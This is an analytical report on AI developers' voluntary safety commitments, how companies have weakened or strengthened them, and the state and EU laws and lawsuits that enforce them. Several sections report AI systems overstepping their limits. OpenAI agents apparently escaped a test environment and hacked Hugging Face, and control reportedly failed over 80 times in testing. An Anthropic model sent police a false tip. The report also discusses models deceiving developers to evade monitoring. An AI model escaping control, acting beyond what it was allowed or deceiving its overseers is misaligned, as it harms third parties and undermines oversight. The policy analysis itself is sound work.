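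**Expected law and government pressure.** The causes of the embedded-assessor arrangements can be difficult to separate. Anthropic cites both its own September pledge and the Accord as background to its arrangement with METR. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for embedded evaluators two weeks before the Accord, and METR had already been reviewing the company's risk reports for a year. Rubio-Licht reported that OpenAI was by then backing the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. A company that expects such a law has reason to start early, to gain experience and influence the details. The Accord may have brought these arrangements forward, but they could well have happened without it.

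Nvidia and xAI will be a better test of the Accord's effect. Neither took part in METR's pilot early in 2026 or has announced an arrangement like Anthropic's. If both have engaged a serious outside auditor by the Accord's deadline of 31 December, the Accord will deserve much of the credit.

Government testing has a similar mix of causes. The Bletchley promise led to little access in its first months, but later agreements with the US centre gave testers a regular role. After June 2026, companies also knew that the Commerce Department could act against a model. Participation in the August framework is therefore not evidence that promises work without pressure, even though the framework is formally voluntary.

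In the table, *well supported* means that the timing is consistent with the promise causing the practice and that the main rival explanations don't fit. *Plausible* means that the promise probably contributed, but other causes could be enough to explain the practice. *Unsupported* means that the practice came before the promise or that there is no evidence the promise had an effect.

| Claimed achievement | Grade | Main reason |
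|---|---|---|
| More companies published safety frameworks | Well supported | Six of the nine later frameworks appeared in the month of the Seoul deadline, including from companies with weak safety records |
| Critics gained a public standard to hold companies to | Well supported | British parliamentarians based their complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Seoul text, and researchers scored companies on the White House text |
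| System cards became normal among large developers | Plausible | OpenAI's practice came first, but the promise may have spread it; customers and later California law also demanded information |
| Governments gained regular access before release | Plausible | Access grew after companies backed the idea at Bletchley, but mainly through later agreements and under growing government pressure |
| Anthropic and OpenAI admitted embedded assessors | Plausible | Both acted soon after the Accord, but earlier work with METR and a bill in Congress also pointed that way |
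| OpenAI and Anthropic began outside testing | Unsupported | Both did so before July 2023 |
| Companies protected model weights better | Unsupported | Little public evidence, and a strong commercial motive |
| Companies became more transparent overall | Unsupported | The five signatories in the table scored about the same in 2025 as in 2023, on harder indicators |
| Models caused less harm | Unsupported | Nobody has compared harm with and without the promises |

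## How companies revise or drop their commitments

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. The policy required tests every three months. The next version, published that October, extended the interval to six months, which would have allowed the same delay. Anthropic (2026) still displays the admission and its reasons for the change on its policy page.

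A company that makes a voluntary promise can usually rewrite it, so a check of compliance at a single date misses how the promise has changed. Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Most of the well-documented revisions are Anthropic's because it also publishes a log of what changed, which doesn't mean that it weakens its promises more than other companies do.

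### Five ways to weaken a promise

The table compares old and new wording for five kinds of change. Anthropic's wording comes from versions 2.2 (2025), 3.0 (2026) and 3.4 (2026) of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Change | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a threshold | Anthropic, May 2026, on new biological and chemical weapons | A model can "significantly help threat actors" | A model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
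| Replacing a duty with an intention | Anthropic, February 2026, on pausing | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Stricter standards for the industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Making a duty depend on rivals | OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
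| Narrowing a definition | Anthropic, May 2025, on who its security must stop | Leaves out "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Leaves out "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" |
| Letting a promise lapse in silence | OpenAI, after July 2023 | "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for alignment research | No published account of whether it kept the promise |

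### Thresholds and definitions

In October 2024 Anthropic raised its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Under the first version of its policy, such a model automatically needed a stronger set of safeguards, known as ASL-3. The revised policy required only further tests and faster work on the safeguards. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold so that it would have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3.

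The May 2026 change in the table is harder to classify because it raised the capability required of a model but lowered the harm required. The February threshold covered models that could significantly help a team with expert support. Under the new one, a model must do work for which a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The harm required fell from weapons "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 to weapons comparable to it or worse. A model that speeds up an expert team without replacing its top specialist might have crossed only the old threshold, while one that replaces the specialist needed for a COVID-scale weapon might cross only the new one. Anthropic said it made the change because the new wording tracks the threat better. That may be right, and the change is at most a partial weakening.

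Google DeepMind's revisions are also mixed. Under its first framework, from May 2024, a model crossed the biological threshold if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known threat. Version 3.0, from September 2025, extended the threshold to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to METR, which quotes the new text, a model now crosses it when its help to people with low to medium resources adds to "expected harm at severe scale". This is harder to test. Researchers can test whether a model helps amateurs complete a laboratory procedure, but Google still has to estimate how much extra harm would follow.

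In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of people its ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing a model. The standard had already left out the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the revision left out other sophisticated insiders too. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat depends on many people getting access to an unguarded model. It said a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, was more likely to give them that access than theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

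This is a reasonable argument about the danger, but the timing was awkward because the revision took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have met the older standard.

### The promise to pause

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy drew the most attention. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures. Version 2.2 still described the whole policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models until safeguards had made the risk acceptable.

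Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help create new biological weapons, for example, it recommends that developers make their systems secure enough that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to succeed. Anthropic's own plan is to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extend them to more uses of the model and share its findings on the most worrying threats with policymakers. Setting out the two in separate columns is unusually candid, because it lets readers see how far the company's plan falls short of its own recommendation. But Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it can't close the gap.

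Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists further aims, which the company calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It promises to grade its own progress on them. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic could always do this, and the original promise was valuable because it limited the company's discretion over when to pause.

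### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed it to release a model only if the model's remaining risk was medium or lower, and made no exception for competitors' actions. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

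The duty to announce an adjustment is useful because outsiders would know that OpenAI had relied on the clause. The other conditions are weaker than they look. Once a rival's dangerous system is available to everyone, a second one may add little to the total risk, so OpenAI could fairly easily meet the condition on overall risk. And if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can weaken its own considerably and still be more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

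Anthropic's version works in the opposite direction. An appendix to version 3.0 sets out when rivals' conduct would make its duties stricter:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety and delay as needed.
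- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

OpenAI keeps its normal requirements unless a rival behaves badly enough, while Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has a clear lead or all its rivals are careful. Neither of Anthropic's conditions is met in the most likely situation, where several developers are close together and some are less careful than others. Outsiders would also struggle to show that either condition had been met, because the evidence is mostly inside competing companies and Anthropic itself expects to have to use its best judgement.

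Google DeepMind similarly wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted comparable ones. Three of the leading developers have therefore made at least some of their promises depend on what the others do, so if each waits for the others, none has to act first.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, about two weeks before the White House commitments, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI more capable than humans. It set up a team and gave itself four years to do the work.

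OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share. In August 2024, Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the company. This was a different promise, since "safety work" could include filters that OpenAI needs for its products anyway.

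OpenAI appears never to have withdrawn the original promise or published a figure that would show whether it is keeping it. The four years don't end until July 2027. The promise covered only the computing power secured by mid-2023, probably a small fraction of what the company has today, so keeping it should now be fairly easy. Silence is harder to detect than the other four changes because there is no new text to compare with the old.

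### Revisions that made policies stronger

Many revisions added protections. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in March 2025 it added one for AI that helps state weapons programmes. In April 2025, OpenAI added reports on how it designs its safeguards.

Companies sometimes revise their commitments in opposite directions on the same risk. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. According to Fortune, tests for disinformation went from mandatory to "a voluntary consideration". Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. At least one of the two companies has probably misjudged the risk, although neither has broken its own policy.

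Anthropic's 2026 rewrite removed its promise to pause but required more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

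METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. After the August edition, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the reports, because Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

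Some of the roadmap's goals have also had results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before its target date. The goal was to match or beat the combined findings of its bug bounty participants. A public goal can evidently motivate a company without being a firm commitment, at least when it doesn't conflict with selling the product.

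### The companies' reasons and the critics' answer

Companies give two main reasons for loosening a rule. One is that they wrote the early rules before they knew how to test models well. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin equivalent to scaling up a model sixfold, but the company later found that it couldn't confidently predict such a margin from its tests. It also found that testing every three months led staff to repeat tests when they could have been improving them.

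The other reason is that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe. In Anthropic's account, if one careful developer stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its influence on policy and its ability to do safety research on the newest models.

This argument assumes that the careful company's own model adds little risk, that its rivals would not slow down if the company did, and that its safety research depends on staying at the frontier. The third assumption is plausible for some research, such as studying behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. The first is harder to accept, because the original promise applied only when Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it described "has not yet arisen".

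The argument is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's belief that good practice spreads by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, describes how job candidates told other companies that they had chosen Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and those companies then became interested in it. If companies can copy a promise in this way, they can also copy the decision to drop it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

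Critics object that a promise to hold back a model matters only when the company would like to release it, and that a promise rewritten at that point never changes a decision. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. Defenders reply that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if its rivals made no similar promises. That is a fair answer to the charge of a breach, but it supports the critics' larger point, because a promise the company could revise on those terms was never very firm.

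A promise that a company can revise still restrains it somewhat, because revising it is embarrassing. When Anthropic revised its commitment, it had to publish the change and accept hostile headlines and the anger of people who had trusted it. The restraint is roughly as strong as the company's dislike of that embarrassment. That may be enough to prevent a rushed release that would bring in a little extra revenue, but probably not to make a company give up its place at the frontier.

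### Learning or retreat?

A company may change a rule because it has learned something or because the rule has become inconvenient. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the company would have made the same change if the old rule had been no burden to keep. Outsiders can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the company's stated reason concerns the danger or the competition, whether the old rule was about to restrict what the company could do, and whether the new rule guards against the same harm.

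Anthropic's decision to allow more time between tests was mostly justifiable on safety grounds. The company doubled the interval after missing a deadline, but it missed by only three days, which suggests that the old deadline was not a serious obstacle to its business. Its reason concerned the quality of the tests, and a company that cared only about safety might well have made the same change. The new policy still required a full assessment whenever effective computing power, a measure that combines hardware and better methods, grew fourfold, so a big jump in a model's training couldn't go untested for six months. However, smaller improvements made after training can add up quickly, and the longer interval allows more of them to accumulate between tests.

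Anthropic's rewrite of its promise to pause was not justified. Its main reason was what competitors might do, but it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it had not discovered that dangerous models were safer than it thought. The old rules were also becoming harder to satisfy. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating the work of junior AI researchers. The new risk reports help outsiders judge the danger, but they are not a substitute for a duty to stop.

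Even if the change was a retreat, it may have been the right decision. If the argument against pausing alone is correct, Anthropic was wrong to make the promise and right to withdraw it. But people who had relied on the promise, such as employees who joined because of it, still lost something.

The law now limits some of these revisions. Both companies keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, covers its obligations under California and European law.

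### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The new policy soon faced a serious test when Anthropic met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company disclosed this on 10 November 2026 in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its first public sale of shares. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

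A company can meet this threshold in two ways under version 3.4. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one, so a measure that normally grows 9-fold in a year would grow 81-fold.

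Anthropic took the second route. According to the passage Zinner quotes, it based the decision on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card covered only that model, while the decision was based on a trend.

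The policy counts expected acceleration, which is a strength because a company that waits for proof may recognise the acceleration only after it has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that this had happened to it before. But expectations are hard to check, and Anthropic redacted forecasts of future models from METR's report on the company's progress. METR had already calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private August risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just below the threshold.

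Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Anthropic's plan at this point is to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings
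- find jailbreaks better than the participants in its bug bounty do
- publish its progress in risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

Parts of the plan were already under way, since Anthropic had launched the security projects in April and finished the jailbreak system in October. The stricter recommendations for this threshold include making a strong argument that even malicious employees couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting them unilaterally. Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have needed specified safeguards before Anthropic could go ahead. The old and new thresholds differ, so it's uncertain whether the old one would have forced a halt in November.

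Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had also delayed training. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants to slow development down and describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral.

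The pause is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes let safety interfere with its plans, but weaker evidence that it would accept a large loss. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, even as criticism from the AI safety community was growing. Because no written promise required the pause, Anthropic can decide for itself when to end it. A pause in general release also does not stop staff from using new models to speed up research, which is the danger the November threshold was designed to catch.

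## State and European laws that enforce companies' own rules

Since January 2026, large AI developers have risked civil penalties in California if they break their published safety policies, even though they write most of the content themselves. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires them to publish a safety framework, follow it and make no materially false or misleading statements about it. New York and the European Union have adopted similar rules.

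### How a promise becomes enforceable

Suppose a company's framework says that, before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2024, a company that skipped the test would have faced criticism and perhaps a deception case. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue the company for not following its framework, and also for making a false statement if it claimed to have run the test.

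But the company decides how much of this risk to take on. If it had written that it "may" run the test, skipping the test would not be a violation. It can also delete the sentence before the next release. SB 53 then gives it 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, but nobody has to approve the change. A promise is therefore enforceable only as worded, and only while it remains in the framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, as saying that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", as long as they follow through.

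Lawmakers left the content of the rules to companies because there was too little evidence about what works, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026). Rules written too early may lock in methods that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime by making companies disclose how they manage risk and letting the state check their claims. Some of the report's writers and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports, so they are not detached observers, though they do call for the law to be strengthened.

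### What SB 53 requires

The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller companies that train such models have lighter duties. The computing threshold is easy to apply but may become outdated, because a company with more efficient training methods could build a dangerous model without crossing it.

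A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to about ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a report, which can be a system card. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outsiders took part. About every three months, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks of internal use. The company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

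SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Developers must report four kinds of incident to the Office of Emergency Services:

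- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

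The deadline is 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. A company that wanted to release a model quickly could decide to accept the penalty, although it would also risk bad publicity and a court finding several violations.

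### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53, and contrasted it with the New York bill. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's, and the ban was dropped.

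| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Largely the same developers | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
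| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, alongside a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

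New York gives developers less time to report incidents than California does, and its new office will give the state some permanent staff working on AI safety. Illinois has also adopted a framework modelled on SB 53, according to Ziosi. A federal law could override all three.

EU law leaves companies less discretion. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. A company that signs must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It has to define measurable tiers for each risk and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. It still chooses where each tier begins and how much risk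 to accept.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to show the Commission that it meets the act's duties without relying on the code, and the Commission has warned companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information.

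The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include ordering a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million, 600 times the most that California can seek for one violation. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the act, not the code, but a signatory that ignored the code would have trouble arguing that it had complied with the act. By early December 2026 the powers had been in force for only four months, too short a time for a contested case to finish.

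### The missing risk tiers

The first prominent test of SB 53 concerned a promise OpenAI had made in order to comply with the law. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to assess each new model on four risks and give it a tier from one to three for each. Each tier calls for different safeguards. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. According to Forlini, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra since May, and none of their system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks.

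OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Its system cards assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It describes the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulation. On this view, a cybersecurity assessment under one framework also satisfies the other.

This defence is reasonable for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons, which both documents cover. It is much weaker for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI could reply that it assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model, and loss of control can be such a risk. Either OpenAI did not make the assessment its framework promises, or it left the summary out of its system card. OpenAI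 might still persuade a court that other parts of the card contained the same information under a different heading.

The Midas Project can't take the allegation to court, since only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. He sued OpenAI two months later, but over a different matter and under older laws.

### An intrusion that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so the only category of reportable incident left was the one for models that deceive their developer. That category applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of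 catastrophe.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside the law's enforcement rules as well as its disclosure rules, although in principle California could still have enforced the duty to follow a framework, which does not depend on harm. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. Wiener has a point about reporting, because SB 1047's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A large intrusion by escaped agents would have had a good chance of meeting that test.

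OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen the law. It proposed extending the law to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. The proposal defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

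The proposal would close the gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed, but would do little more. In another case from July, an Anthropic model used a public form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. This was an unauthorised act against a public body, but OpenAI's definition would probably exclude it because it didn't bypass security or expose confidential information.

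OpenAI also stood to gain from the proposal. It had already disclosed its own intrusion, so a new duty would mainly burden its rivals, and it made the request while California officials were looking into the company. The proposal may have merit anyway. In November, Ziosi still listed the reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to improve.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in late summer 2026. He served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

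The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its cover: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and the state's public nuisance law, which deals with conduct that harms a whole community. The cover does not cite SB 53. EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* states more generally that no law has an exemption for AI.

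The claim about deception matters most for voluntary commitments. According to Bonta, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in secure environments that models could not break out of. He alleges that it used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, removed safeguards during testing, and for weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

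If he is right about those statements, the FTC could bring this kind of case at the federal level but has little encouragement to do so. The claim of constant oversight is specific enough for a court to compare with the company's logs.

The older law has practical advantages over SB 53. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, an end to the unfair practices and the return of money people and organisations lost. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. It would take 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53, but California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person a company misled. SB 53 provides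 only for penalties, so a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would have to be made under another law.

The nuisance claim is harder to predict. California won a long nuisance case against makers of lead paint, but in 2021 a California judge rejected a similar claim against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI can argue that an intrusion into one company's servers, to which it has since responded, is not a continuing harm to the public. Bonta argues that it was one of many incidents. His office says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

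That admission shows that a subpoena can uncover information a company hasn't disclosed voluntarily. But Bonta said OpenAI otherwise sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published a technical report and an independent report, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The fact that rivals have the same problem may help OpenAI against the claim that its conduct was unfair or a nuisance, but it does little to answer the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own controls.

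Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over most of its rivals. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, it signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. One commitment is to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. A regulator can thus make a promise binding by contract, without a new law, if the company needs something from the regulator.

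### Florida and the private suits

Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than five months before California. Nonprofits followed with two private suits in the autumn, which are not class actions because the nonprofits are suing in their own names. None of the four cases had reached trial by early December.

| Plaintiff | Filed (2026) | Defendants | Main legal basis | Main request |
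|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | OpenAI and Altman | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability, public nuisance | Penalties, damages and limits on ChatGPT; since September, limits on developing models |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | 29 September | OpenAI | California's computer crime law | An order to prevent more hacking |
| Four nonprofits | November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | California's Unfair Competition Law | A court order against the companies' practices |
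| California | 16 November | OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance | Penalties, repayment and changes to OpenAI's practices |

**Florida.** The state's original suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman was mostly about ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children. It makes ten claims (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*), and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

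On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT, and stop the company from misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is. The motion cites the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents with agents. Florida is in effect asking a county-level court for the power to halt development, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives anyone.

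Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such a restriction, since its leaders have "asked the government to tie them to the mast". The argument is clever but unfair to Altman, who two weeks earlier had called for federal regulation and for help in coordinating an international treaty to slow AI development. Those measures would also bind OpenAI's competitors, whereas Florida's injunction would stop only OpenAI. In response to the chatbot suits by Florida and other states, OpenAI has said it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

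LASST argues in its suit that OpenAI itself broke into Hugging Face's computers through its agents, so the case does not depend on what OpenAI promised. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars a developer from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". One difficulty is that the computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked computer sue, and LASST does not own Hugging Face's servers. Another is that the law applies to access made knowingly, and OpenAI says it did not know.

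Because the four nonprofits are suing five developers, they avoid OpenAI's objection that California singled it out. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand. Under this law, a private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property. California's highest court accepted in 2023 that staff time an organisation diverts to counter an unlawful practice can count as such a loss. The nonprofits could meet the requirement this way, but they will have to prove that they diverted staff time.

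### Do enforceable promises become weaker?

A law that punishes broken promises gives companies an obvious reason to promise less. Their lawyers can replace "will" with "may", remove figures and move ambitious aims into documents that the law doesn't cover. If this were happening on a large scale, definite promises should have started to disappear from frameworks around September 2025, when SB 53 passed, or January 2026, when it took effect.

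Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and that timing fits this pattern. But Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already made some of their promises depend on what rivals did months before Newsom signed the law.

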